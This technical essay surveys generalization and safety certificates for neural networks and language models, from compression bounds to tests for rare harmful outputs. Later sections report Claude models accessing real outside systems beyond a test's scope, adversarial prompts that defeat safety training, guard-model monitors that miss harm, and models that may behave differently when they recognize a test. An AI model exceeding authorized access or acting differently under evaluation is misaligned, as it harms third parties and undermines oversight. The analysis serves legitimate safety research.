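Judging by its published size and bound, the CIFAR-10 network with the 58.2% bound misclassifies about a third of its own training images, whereas an ordinary image network has a test error of around 6%. For ImageNet, the same calculation gives a training error of 73% or 74%, compared with 35% for the network that Zhou and colleagues certified. The later bound is lower even though its network is far worse, because shortening the network's description reduced the penalty by more than it raised the training error.

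Zhang and Louis make a related criticism. When they repeated the method with different amounts of data, the compressed network's training error was large and rose toward its test error as the data grew. They conclude that the bound mostly measures the quality of the compression and does little to explain why the original network generalizes. They also object that the KL divergence stayed flat as the data grew. But the length formula predicts this when the number of coordinates is fixed, and their tests fixed it at either 3,500 or 10,000.

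People might well use the compressed MobileNet, since engineers already prune and quantize networks for phones, but the bound certifies only that its error is at most 96.5%. They would have no reason to use the subspace networks, which take no less computation to run because the d coordinates have to be expanded into all D weights before the network can make a prediction. *Measuring trainable degrees of freedom in materials graph neural networks* (2026) notes that random-subspace training does not reduce the size of the deployed architecture.

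One remedy is to use the compressed network only as a step in the proof. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) starts from the fact that whenever the original network is wrong, either the compressed network is wrong too or the two disagree. The original network's error rate is therefore at most the compressed network's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. Estimating the disagreement rate requires fresh images but no labels.

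They tested this on a standard CIFAR-10 network with a test error of 5.8%. Its compressed stand-in had a test error of 15.0% and a certificate of 20.2%, and accounting for the disagreement between the two networks raised the certificate for the original to 35.1%. The original gets a worse certificate than the stand-in, despite its lower test error, because the bound counts every disagreement as an error by the original, although the original is right in most of them. The stand-in's certificate was also close to being a held-out test, because half of the training data had gone into pretraining the stand-in, and the compressed adjustment, about 250 bits long, improved it only marginally, if at all.

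The method is useful when labels are expensive. In this case, the 9,000 images used to measure disagreement came from CIFAR-10's training set, so they already had labels. If the original network's error rate on those images matched its test error, an ordinary test-set bound computed from them would have been about 6.5% at the same 99% confidence.

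## How did the bounds reach billion-parameter language models?

The compression method does not carry over directly from image classifiers to language models. The usual loss for a language model has no maximum, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. The tokens in a text are not independent examples. Language models also have far more weights than image classifiers, which makes a short description harder to find. Lotfi and colleagues addressed each problem in 2023, but the models they certified could barely write a sentence. Since then, the main progress has come from counting examples differently and finding better codes.

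### Documents as examples

A single token to which the model gives a probability near zero can produce an enormous loss. Prediction smoothing limits the loss by mixing the model's prediction with a uniform guess over the vocabulary of V tokens:

smoothed probability = (1 − α) × (model's probability) + α/V

The smoothed probability is never below α/V, so the loss is never above log₂(V/α). For GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and α = 0.1, the maximum loss is 18.9 bits, and smoothing adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss on any token. The penalty in the code-length bound is proportional to the range of the loss, so a larger α reduces the penalty but tends to raise the training loss. Lotfi and colleagues tuned α after training and counted it as part of the model's description.

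To get independent examples, they treated each document as one example, with its average loss per token as the loss. Their data set, OpenWebText, has nine billion tokens but only several million documents, so the description has to be kilobytes long rather than megabytes. Computing the training loss on every document would have taken three days on eight GPUs. They used a random 10,000 documents instead, which took 45 minutes on one GPU and added roughly 0.2 bits to the bound.

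For the compression, they developed SubLoRA, which combines random-subspace training with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a way to restrict how training changes a weight matrix. A 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 entries. LoRA keeps them fixed and adds the product of a 768-by-r matrix and an r-by-768 matrix. With r = 4, there are only 6,144 numbers to train. SubLoRA then restricts these numbers, across the whole network, to a random subspace, so that far fewer numbers are needed to describe the result.

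The next table gives results for networks with GPT-2 Small's architecture, which has 124 million weights. Uniform guessing has a loss of 15.62 bits per token.

| Training method | Bound (bits per token) | Loss on validation text |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| LoRA alone | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random subspace alone | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |

The SubLoRA bound is fairly close to the loss it limits, but the model performs poorly. Its loss of 10.53 bits is equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 1,500 tokens, compared with about 20 for the ordinary network. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that the SubLoRA model often produces ungrammatical text. Still, the bounds depend on the structure of language. When the researchers shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bounds rose, and the one for next-token error became vacuous.

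Lotfi and colleagues also certified networks with up to 849 million weights. The bounds for the four larger networks were between 11.95 and 12.10 bits, slightly better than the bound for the smallest. The researchers conclude from this that larger language models are not simply better at regurgitating their training data. That conclusion seems too strong, because the differences are small and the bounds on next-token error show no trend with size. A network that fits in a few kilobytes also has little room to memorize text, unlike an ordinary network with 849 million weights.

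### Tokens as examples

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, raised the number of examples from millions to billions by counting tokens. The proof of Hoeffding's inequality uses independence only to split the mean of a product into a product of means. Azuma's inequality, from 1967, does without independence. For each token, take the model's expected loss given the preceding text, minus its actual loss. This difference has mean zero whatever the preceding text was. One can therefore average over the last token first, with everything before it held fixed, then over the second-to-last, and so on back to the start. Each step contributes the same factor as in Hoeffding's proof. (A sequence of differences like this is called a martingale difference sequence.)

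This gives the same code-length bound, with n as the number of tokens and the penalty multiplied by the range of the smoothed loss.

With nine billion tokens, the description could be long enough for a working language model. Quantizing the published GPT-2 Small gave a bound of 7.61 bits per token, and the quantized model wrote fluent English. Training with compressed matrices gave a slightly looser bound of 7.65 bits.

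Lotfi and colleagues then computed bounds for LLaMA 2, Meta's family of models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They took versions that other researchers had quantized and measured their loss on Amber, a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens. They did not know what text Meta had used for training, but the theorem does not require the training text and the measured text to be the same. The table gives the bounds for versions with 2 bits per weight, at 95% confidence.

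| Model | Bound (bits per token) | Bound on next-token error | Chat version (bits per token) | Chat version, next-token error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 4.28 | 47.6% | 4.54 | 49.1% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 4.52 | 47.9% | 4.77 | 49.8% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 6.14 | 56.2% | 6.40 | 58.3% |
| Uniform guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% | 14.97 | 99.99% |

(A shorter table in the paper gives 6.39 bits for the 70B model, but its error rates are those of the chat version.)

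The largest model, with 70B parameters, has the worst bound because of its size. At 2 bits per weight, it takes up 140 billion bits, or about one bit for every nine tokens of Amber. This adds about 20 percentage points to the bound on its next-token error, compared with about 6 points for the 7B model. The 70B model predicts the text better, but not by enough to make up the difference.

Meta made the chat versions by training the original models further for dialogue. Lotfi and colleagues infer from the looser bounds that this training hurts generalization in next-token prediction. But a chat model and its original have nearly the same compressed size, so the penalty is nearly the same for both. The bounds differ because the chat models are worse at predicting web text, as expected after training on conversations. The comparison doesn't show a larger generalization gap, and it doesn't measure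 how well the chat models behave in conversation.

### What a token-level bound covers

The theorem limits the model's expected loss if each next token were redrawn while the text before it stayed the same. It does not cover new contexts. If the training text contains "The capital of France is", the redrawn token will almost always be "Paris", and a model that has memorized the sentence will do well. But at the start of a new sentence, many continuations are possible, and memorizing the one in the training text helps little. Lotfi and colleagues estimated with LLaMA 2 7B that the possible next tokens remain varied even far into a passage. A good token-level bound therefore requires some generalization, but not the ability to handle unfamiliar text.

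They also report that the bounded quantity, estimated with tokens drawn from LLaMA 2 7B, correlates at 98% or 99% with performance on other language tasks. This is weak support because the comparison used only four sizes of GPT-2, and almost any measure that improves steadily with size would correlate well. The restriction to known contexts matters less in some applications, such as antibody design, where biologists often mutate existing antibodies and language models can propose the changes.

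Bounds for simpler models help interpret the 7.61 bits. A Markov chain predicts the next token from counts of short token sequences. The best Markov chain bound was 10.5 bits, for a chain that used only the previous token. With four tokens of context, the tables of counts grew so large that the bounds became vacuous. GPT-2 therefore learned something that such tables cannot store compactly. But a version of GPT-2 restricted to the previous four tokens had a bound of 7.9 bits, so nearly all of the certified performance comes from very short-range patterns.

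Quantization can also erase information that a model has memorized. In a separate experiment, Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 networks on number sequences that followed simple rules and on random ones. As they quantized the networks more coarsely, the networks lost the memorized random sequences much sooner than the rules. The quantized model that a bound certifies could therefore lack facts that the original model still stores, including some that its developers don't want it to contain.

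### Bounds for models that grow with their data

The LLaMA bounds get worse as the models grow, partly because the amount of text stays fixed. Developers usually add data as they add weights. For a given amount of training computation, about 20 tokens per weight gives the best results, a rule called Chinchilla scaling after the DeepMind model used to demonstrate it. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models trained in this proportion.

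They also improved the theorem. Azuma's inequality allows for the possibility that every token's loss swings across its full range, but most losses vary much less. Finzi and colleagues proved an inequality that uses the variation actually observed. With losses measured in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits), the bound is the original model's training loss plus

C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + (loss added by quantization)

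where C is the code length in nats divided by the number of training tokens, and Σ measures how much the losses vary. The √(2C) is the cost of smoothing. The large factor ln V, about 11 nats, now multiplies C instead of its square root, which helps because C is well below 1.

In their example, a model has 3 bits and 20 training tokens per weight, so C is about 1/9. The leading term is then about 1.2 nats, whereas Azuma's inequality would give about 2.6. Smoothing adds 0.47 nats, quantization 0.1 and variation 0.03, for a total of about 1.8. Adding the training loss of around 2 nats gives a bound of about 3.8, compared with 11 for uniform guessing.

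They tested the formula on Pythia, a family of open models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. For each size, they chose the version trained on about 20 tokens per weight and quantized it to 4 bits per weight. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because quantizing it failed. Both the bound and the training loss improved with size. But with 4 bits per weight and a fixed ratio of weights to tokens, C stays constant, and so do the two largest terms in the penalty. Only the terms for variation and quantization shrank, and together they came to a fraction of a nat. Many open models were trained on more than 20 tokens per weight, which would tighten their bounds.

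The penalty can keep shrinking only if larger models need fewer bits per weight. Finzi and colleagues looked for evidence of this using prequential coding, which describes a model by its training data. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits the first batch of text, using the network's predictions to shorten the message, and both train their networks on that batch. They repeat this for every batch, so the receiver ends up with the trained network. The full message also encodes the text itself, so Finzi and colleagues subtracted the number of bits the final network would need to encode that text. The remainder grew only as the square root of the number of weights. But the subtraction doesn't leave a code that could be used to rebuild the network, so the result is an estimate, not a proof. Prequential coding also gave worse bounds than quantization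 for every Pythia model they tested, though they extrapolate that it would give better bounds starting at 20 to 30 billion weights.

### Requential coding

*Requential Coding*, published in July 2026, replaces this estimate with a valid code. The code also describes a network by its training data, but the network generates that data itself, and the code records only which samples to train on.

1. A student network and a teacher network start with the same weights. The teacher trains on real text, which puts it slightly ahead of the student.

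2. The student produces a numbered series of candidate batches by sampling text from its own predictions, with a random seed fixed in advance.

3. A selection rule compares the two networks' probabilities and picks one candidate, in such a way that the chosen batch has the same distribution as text sampled from the teacher.

4. The code records the number of the chosen candidate.

5. The student trains on that batch, the teacher trains on more real text, and the process repeats.

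Anyone with the list of recorded numbers can rebuild the student exactly by regenerating the chosen batches and repeating the training, without the teacher or the real text.

If the two networks agree, the first candidate batch is suitable, and recording its number takes almost no space. If the teacher is 2^k times as likely as the student to produce a certain kind of batch, finding one takes about 2^k candidates, and recording its number takes about k bits. On average, each step adds roughly the KL divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's. Accepting any suitable batch saves bits compared with prequential coding, which has to specify the exact text in each batch, including everything unpredictable about it. Hinton and van Camp's scheme for noisy weights saves bits for the same reason.

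Producing the code would be far too slow, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the KL divergence, and a batch can contain half a million tokens. But a generalization bound depends only on the code's length, so the researchers sampled each batch directly from the teacher and added up the KL divergences. This takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training, because each of the two networks needs a full training run and the sampling takes a third of a run. Getting the shortest codes takes more computation, because the researchers also periodically reset the teacher to the student's weights and retrained it on real text until it was as good as before. The reset brings the two networks closer together without adding to the code. The measured length is an expected value, but the researchers estimate that for a model with 100 million weights the real length would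 be within 1% of it.

For models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the code used close to 1 bit per weight. In Finzi and colleagues' formula, this gives a penalty of about 0.7 nats per token, compared with about 2.1 nats for 4-bit weights. The experiments covered models with up to a billion weights, and at the larger sizes the bounds were better than those for a hypothetical 4-bit quantization with no loss of accuracy.

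The bounds also improved with scale because larger models had lower training losses and, beyond the smallest sizes, needed fewer bits per weight. On a fixed two billion tokens of text, read character by character, the bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. Earlier compression bounds for image classifiers had worsened as the networks grew. If the number of bits per weight keeps falling, the proven gap will shrink toward zero, but this is an extrapolation.

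The paper also reports that the bound predicts overfitting. As a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling, but the bound was lowest after about one pass. This result follows partly from the method, because the code gets longer with every training step, even if the network later forgets what it learned.

Unlike a bound with a learned prior, this one accounts for all of the student's training, starting from random weights. But it covers only the student, which trained on synthetic text, and not the teacher that trained on real text. No one can compute the code from a finished model's weights, so to certify an existing model, one would have to train a student to imitate it and certify the student instead. Like the other token-level bounds, this one covers only contexts that occur in the data.

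### Two attempts to certify the original model

Two papers from February 2026 offer guarantees for language models without changing their weights. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* measures a model's complexity by its internal features. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If the data activate P of the m features in the dictionary, the complexity is

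P ln(em/P)

which is slightly more than the logarithm of the number of ways to choose P features out of m. The proof applies a union bound over these choices. It then adds the loss caused by replacing the internal state with its reconstruction, so that the result covers the original model.

The formula leaves out the weights of both networks, which are fixed before the researchers draw the held-out sample used in the bound. The proof also assumes that a fixed pool of P features is enough for nearly all inputs. Under these conditions, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the original model's loss directly, and the researchers concede that this bound would be tighter. The feature-based bound becomes nonvacuous at about 50,000 samples, where a direct test would have a margin of only about 0.1 bits.

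The paper defends its bound as an explanation of why language models generalize. But the bound uses held-out data, so the theorem would hold equally well for a model that had only memorized its training text. The number of active features affects how loose this proof's bound is, but the proof doesn't connect that number to what happened in training. The researchers also found that random noise activates many more features than ordinary text does, which could help detect unusual inputs regardless of the bound's merits.

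Bazinet and colleagues assume much less. Their method compares the original model with a stand-in, and it works for any original and any stand-in that has its own guarantee. Besides the image classifiers, they tested it on versions of GPT-2 and DistilBERT (another small language model) that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative.

Not needing labels helps when sorting reviews, since a person may have to supply the right answers. It helps little with next-token prediction because the text itself contains the right answer, so anyone with fresh text could test the original model directly.

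### Bounds on solving problems

Next-token loss is only loosely related to whether a model gives correct answers. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) proved lower bounds on accuracy. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the ones that pass the check more likely.

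The code-length bound needs examples from a distribution that is the same for every model, but a model's answers are random, and their distribution depends on its weights. Zhu and colleagues separated out the randomness with the Gumbel-max trick. For each token in the vocabulary, they draw a random number from a fixed distribution (the Gumbel distribution), add it to the logarithm of the model's probability for that token, and choose the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. An example now consists of a problem and a table of random numbers, which together with the model's weights determine the answer. The trick is convenient but not essential, since one could also bound the model's average accuracy over problems and estimate its accuracy on the training problems from new answers generated after training.

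They started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. The base model is part of the code, so only the changes to it count toward the length. They kept these changes small in three steps.

1. They trained a teacher with reinforcement learning, using an ordinary LoRA adapter with far too many numbers for a useful bound.

2. They trained a student to imitate the teacher. The student had only 16 adjustable numbers for each of 249 weight matrices, or 3,984 in all. It wrote its own answers, and training moved its probability for each token toward the teacher's.

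3. They rounded the 3,984 numbers to five shared values and applied a variable-length code.

The code-length bound places no restriction on how training finds the student, so the teacher's size does not loosen the bound. Without the teacher, the bounds were 15% worse on average. The last column of the table gives the gap between the student's measured accuracy and its guaranteed accuracy, calculated from their formula at 95% confidence.

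| Domain | Problems | Code length (bits) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, and their guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's measured accuracy. So the theorem certifies that training improved accuracy. Some of the improvement may come from following format instructions better, since a correct database query without the required tags counted as a failure.

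Zhu and colleagues note that many deployed models have far more than 4 billion weights, and that no one has shown that such a short description would preserve their accuracy. As with the bounds for prompts, the examples may not have been new to the base model. All four collections draw on data sets that were public before Qwen3.5's release in February 2026, so the model may well have trained on some of them.

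They also acknowledge that the guarantee covers only new problems from the same distribution as the training problems. For a different distribution, they provide a second theorem, which requires checkable problems from the new domain. They used it to test each student on the other three domains. Nine of the twelve guarantees were above the base model's accuracy. The largest margin was 25.9 points, for the mathematics student on general knowledge.

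The second theorem has no term for code length because the student had not trained on the new problems. It is a test-set bound, and the same kind of bound would have worked in the original domain. Each training stage ran for 200 steps with 64 problems per step, so it used at most 12,800 problems out of several hundred thousand. A test on 4,096 of the unused problems would have given a margin of about 2 points instead of 6 to 11. It would also have covered the teacher, which was more accurate than the student.

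## Can statistical bounds rule out rare harmful behavior?

The best reinforcement-learning bound still left a gap of 6 percentage points, which allows 60,000 more failures per million answers than occurred in testing. That may be acceptable for database queries, but not for behavior that would be intolerable even once in a million answers. A service that handles ten requests a second receives about 315 million a year, so a failure rate of one in a million means about 315 failures a year.

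If the loss counts only dangerous behavior as an error, the certificate bounds the rate of that behavior, but it has to show that this rate is tiny. Counting every error and giving disasters a much larger weight doesn't avoid this problem, because a large weight widens the range of the loss, which widens the bound's margin.

### How many samples a rare failure takes

If a model fails at a rate of p or more, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly exp(−pn). To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, this chance must be no more than 0.05, which gives

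n ≥ ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million therefore takes about 3 million independent tests without a single failure. (The square-root formula would require 1.5 trillion, so the exact calculation matters a great deal here.)

For a code-length bound on the training data, the model gets only its share of the failure probability, 0.05 × 2^(−L), and the requirement becomes

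n ≥ (L ln 2 + ln 20) / p

With a 1,000-bit description, the numerator is 693 + 3, so the bound requires about 700 million training examples, and the model must not fail on any of them.

| Failure rate to rule out | Held-out test, no failures | Held-out test, one failure | Training data, 1,000-bit model, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 70,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 7 million |
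| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 700 million |

A thousand bits is also a very short description of a language model. The reinforcement-learning students had descriptions of 3,400 to 8,000 bits, not counting the base model, and would need 2.4 to 5.5 billion problems. LLaMA 2 7B at 2 bits per weight would need about 10¹⁶ examples, thousands of times the number of tokens in Amber. Of these methods, only the held-out test is feasible for rare failures.

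### Counting failures with the Clopper-Pearson interval

When some tests fail, the standard way to bound the true failure rate is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. If x of n tests fail, the upper end of the 95% interval is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%. The lower end is the rate at which x or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%. Like Langford's exact interval for the weather rule, the Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true rate with at least the stated probability for any number of tests.

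*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a hacking challenge on a simulated network that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave to Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. If the runs were independent, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the rate of such runs is about 10% to 36%. The interval applies to further runs of the same challenge with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off, not to ordinary use.

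With no failures in n tests, the interval runs from zero to 1 − 0.025^(1/n). Lowering the upper end to one in a million takes 3.7 million tests, compared with 3 million for the one-sided calculation, because half of the interval's 5% error probability is assigned to a lower limit, which is unnecessary for a safety certificate. The number of tests also has to be fixed in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the interval looks good has more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

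### Bounds on harmful responses to one prompt

A language model picks its tokens at random, so it can give thousands of harmless answers to a prompt and then a harmful one. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability of a harmful response to a single fixed prompt. An oracle (a program, classifier or person) decides which responses are harmful.

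The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. Adding up the probabilities of the different harmful responses a search finds therefore gives a lower bound on the true probability of harm. The guarantee is deductive, and it holds however unsystematic the search is.

They tested Microsoft's Phi-4 and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on prompts asking for dangerous or criminal help, with responses of up to 128 tokens. In three of the four experiments, the oracle counted a response as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms. The next table compares the new lower bound with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from ordinary sampling. Each method was limited to 1,000 generated tokens, and the model sampled each token from its ten most likely options.

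| Model | Subject of the prompt | Interval from sampling | New lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Explosives, for a stated peaceful purpose | 0 to 26.4% | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Explosives, for a bomb | 0 to 5.2% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Breaking into a neighbor's Wi-Fi | 0 to 9.2% | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Robbing a bank | 0 to 10.2% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

The last column, the new result, shows that harmful responses are possible where sampling found none. But a safety certificate needs an upper limit, and the only upper limits here come from sampling. Those limits are loose because, judging by the published intervals, 1,000 tokens were enough for only 12 to 69 responses.

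The largest lower bound in the paper is 1.34 × 10⁻⁶, for the bank prompt at a lower temperature (which controls how random the model's choices are). The upper limit in that case is 10%, so the true probability could be anywhere from about one in 750,000 to one in ten. A very small lower bound isn't reassuring either, because the search may have missed most of the harmful responses.

Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful responses they found that the model cannot be certified as safe. That is right if "safe" means that harmful responses have zero probability, but hardly any language model would meet that standard, because ordinary sampling gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability.

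In *BEAVER* (2025, revised November 2026), Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues object that a one-sided bound can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. Their method gives both a lower and an upper bound on the probability of a violation. It explores the most likely responses first and keeps three totals: the probability of responses that satisfy the oracle, of responses that violate it, and of everything still unresolved. The lower bound is the total for violations, and the upper bound is that total plus the unresolved probability.

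They applied it to five open models with 4 to 70 billion weights, using 300 adversarial prompts for each of three tasks. They cut responses off at 16 or 32 tokens and called a prompt safe if the probability of a violation was at most 10%. On the toxic text task, the smallest model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, was safe on 142 prompts and risky on 54, and the other 104 were unresolved.

To certify that the probability of harmful output is at most one in a million, the method would have to resolve all but a millionth of the probability. For Qwen3-4B on toxic text, 50 times as much computation reduced the average unresolved probability only from 27% to 18%. Harmless answers are part of the difficulty, because a refusal can be phrased in a great many ways, each of them unlikely. In a separate experiment, 301 of a reasoning model's chains of thought contained a decision to refuse, but the method could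 certify only one of the answers that followed as safe.

Wadhwa and colleagues also use the Clopper-Pearson interval to generalize from 300 prompts to the collection they were sampled from. For every model, at least 42% of the prompts in a task about leaked email addresses are risky, with 95% confidence, which is again a lower limit on the danger. For Qwen3-4B on toxic text, the interval is 14% to 23%, but it covers only the share of prompts that the method classifies as risky. If the prompts it leaves unresolved are also counted as possibly risky, the upper limit rises to about 58%.

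Several groups try to estimate the probability of rare harmful outputs instead of bounding it. The 2026 paper *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* offers a more efficient estimate for use in deployment decisions, without a guarantee. Other groups estimate the probability from a network's weights, also without proof.

### When another model judges the harm

Nobody can read millions of responses, so the oracle is often another neural network. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) combines a language model with a guard model, a network trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The guard checks the response each time the language model finishes a claim, which is roughly a sentence. If the claim looks risky, the system deletes it and generates another.

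The risk of a response is 1 minus the probability that the guard gives to "safe". Kang and colleagues average this risk over a calibration set of prompts, then calculate an upper limit on the average for new prompts from the same distribution. They use the smaller of two limits, one of which comes from inverting the kl formula. So the certificate is a test-set bound with the guard's score as the loss. (The theorem is written as though it limited the risk of each response, but the inequalities in the proof concern the average.)

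A second theorem gives a method for selecting settings of the system that keep the risk below a chosen level. The method divides the failure probability among the candidate settings, as in the union bound. The experiments tested two Llama models on prompts from two collections of harmful requests, with added strings of text optimized to defeat the models' safety training. When the chosen level was 10%, the measured risk was below 10% for every certified setting.

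C-SafeGen's bound barely counts harmful responses that the guard rates as safe. If the guard gives yes-or-no verdicts, the true rate of harm is at most the share of responses it flags plus the share that are harmful but that it passes. Bazinet and colleagues similarly added a disagreement rate to their certificate for the compressed network. C-SafeGen bounds the share of flagged responses but not the share of harmful ones that pass.

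Even a good guard can miss enough harmful responses to matter. If 5% of a model's responses are harmful and the guard misses one harmful response in 50, then about one in every 1,000 responses that get through is harmful, although the guard scores them all as safe. Using the same guard to filter and score the responses makes this worse, because the harmful responses that pass the filter are exactly the ones the guard scores as safe. Measuring the misses requires a more reliable judge, and ruling out a rate above one in a million requires 3 million verdicts from that judge.

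Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the quality of the guard. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) explains why good average performance isn't enough. A model used as a judge can favor wrong answers with high confidence on an identifiable class of cases, and discarding low-confidence cases doesn't remove these mistakes.

Confident mistakes also limit certified abstention, in which a model declines to answer when the evidence for its answer is weak. *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2025) measures this evidence by each token's lift, the difference between the logarithms of its probability under the model and under a generic baseline. The system answers if the average lift is above a threshold, which is set using 500 calibration examples. The paper reports that, on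 average over eight data sets, the system answered 77% of questions and about 2% of those answers were wrong.

The proof does not support a guarantee of a 2% error rate, because the main theorem bounds only the average lift. The published calibration procedure sets the threshold from the lifts, without using the 2% target or any record of which answers were right. A model with the same probabilities and no correct answers would therefore get the same threshold. In the experiments, the thresholds came from validation data on which the risk was about 2%, so the reported figures are ordinary measurements.

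A sound certificate has to count errors. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions, where an answer key identifies the wrong answers, and defines risk as the error rate among the answers the system keeps. For a threshold fixed in advance, the binomial calculation applies directly. If a system kept 385 of 500 calibration answers (77%), it could certify a risk of at most 2% at 95% confidence only if at most two or three of them were wrong.

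Even a valid 2% certificate would count a wrong date and a dangerous treatment the same. On 100 medical examples chosen because the model was confidently and dangerously wrong, the lift method blocked 96% of the errors, compared with 18% to 31% for the alternatives. Akter and colleagues say that the 96% figure is not certified and that high-stakes uses would need separate detectors for harm.

### When use differs from testing

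All of these sample sizes assume, as Zhu and colleagues' reinforcement-learning bounds do, that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs. The damage from breaking this assumption is easy to calculate if the change is limited. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in testing, Q(x) its probability in use, and f(x) the probability that the model fails on it. If no input is more than R times as likely in use as in testing, then

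Σ Q(x) f(x) ≤ R × Σ P(x) f(x)

The failure rate in use is therefore at most R times the failure rate in testing. It equals that limit when every failure is on an input that is R times as likely in use as in testing. When R = 100, guaranteeing a failure rate of at most one in a million in use requires showing a rate of at most one in 100 million in testing, which takes 300 million samples without a failure. If some inputs occur in use but never in testing, no finite R exists and the inequality gives no limit.

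Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much a rate can depend on the choice of inputs. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models might have had internet access. It found three cases of unauthorized access to real outside systems, or one in 47,000. After finding a fourth case, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious, so the four cases amount to one in 120 million. The two rates differ by a factor of about 2,600, although the second counts only one more incident than the first.

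Neither figure would support a Clopper-Pearson interval for the models' general behavior. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, with the same kind of misconfiguration, so they were not independent. The larger search also relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. The original scan had missed the set of transcripts containing the fourth incident.

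An adversary can make R large by sending only inputs that cause failures. If those inputs make up a millionth of the test distribution and the model always fails on them, this raises the failure rate from one in a million to 100%. An adversary can also repeat one prompt. The lower bound for the bank prompt is a probability of 1.34 × 10⁻⁶ per response, and at that rate a million attempts would produce at least one harmful response with probability 74%.

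Including attacks in the test provides evidence only about similar attacks. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled prompts from a fixed collection of 32 or 50 requests per task, each combined with 100 to 200 adversarial instructions. Their intervals apply only to that collection, so they don't cover newly invented attacks.

A guarantee against adversaries has to hold for every prompt. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, obtain one by adding a guide model, a small language model trained only on text about the permitted subject. The main model proposes a response y of N tokens to a prompt x. The system returns it only if the main model's probability for y is at most 2^(kN) times G(y), the guide's probability for it, where k is a chosen constant. After T rejected proposals the system declines to answer. For every prompt x,

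probability of returning y ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

On each attempt, the system rejects y unless its probability of proposing y was at most 2^(kN) × G(y). There are at most T attempts, so the probability that it outputs y is at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y). The guide does not take the prompt as input, so no prompt can change this bound.

The test used a version of Llama 3 as the main model and a guide model about a fortieth of its size. The main model alone scored 73.4% on a standard set of medical questions. The score fell to 66.7% when the probability of each unwanted response in a test collection was limited to 10⁻⁵, and to 47.7% when the limit was 10⁻¹⁰.

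The limit applies to each response separately, however, and unwanted responses are too numerous to list. Emde and colleagues suggest that a service with ten requests a second could aim for a limit of about 10⁻⁹ if it can tolerate one unwanted response a year. But if there were 1,000 different unwanted responses, each with a probability at that limit, their total probability would be one in a million per request, and the service would produce about 315 of them a year.

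The guide also evaluates a response without its context. A guide trained on tax advice would allow "Once a year" as an answer to a question about showering, because it is a good answer to a question about filing taxes. The researchers expect their system to keep a model on its subject, but not to make it behave well within that subject.

### Models that recognize a test

A model can also break the sampling assumption by behaving differently when its input looks like a test. The certificate then covers only its behavior on those inputs. More samples of the same kind don't help, because even 3 million passes place no limit on what the model does when it doesn't detect a test.

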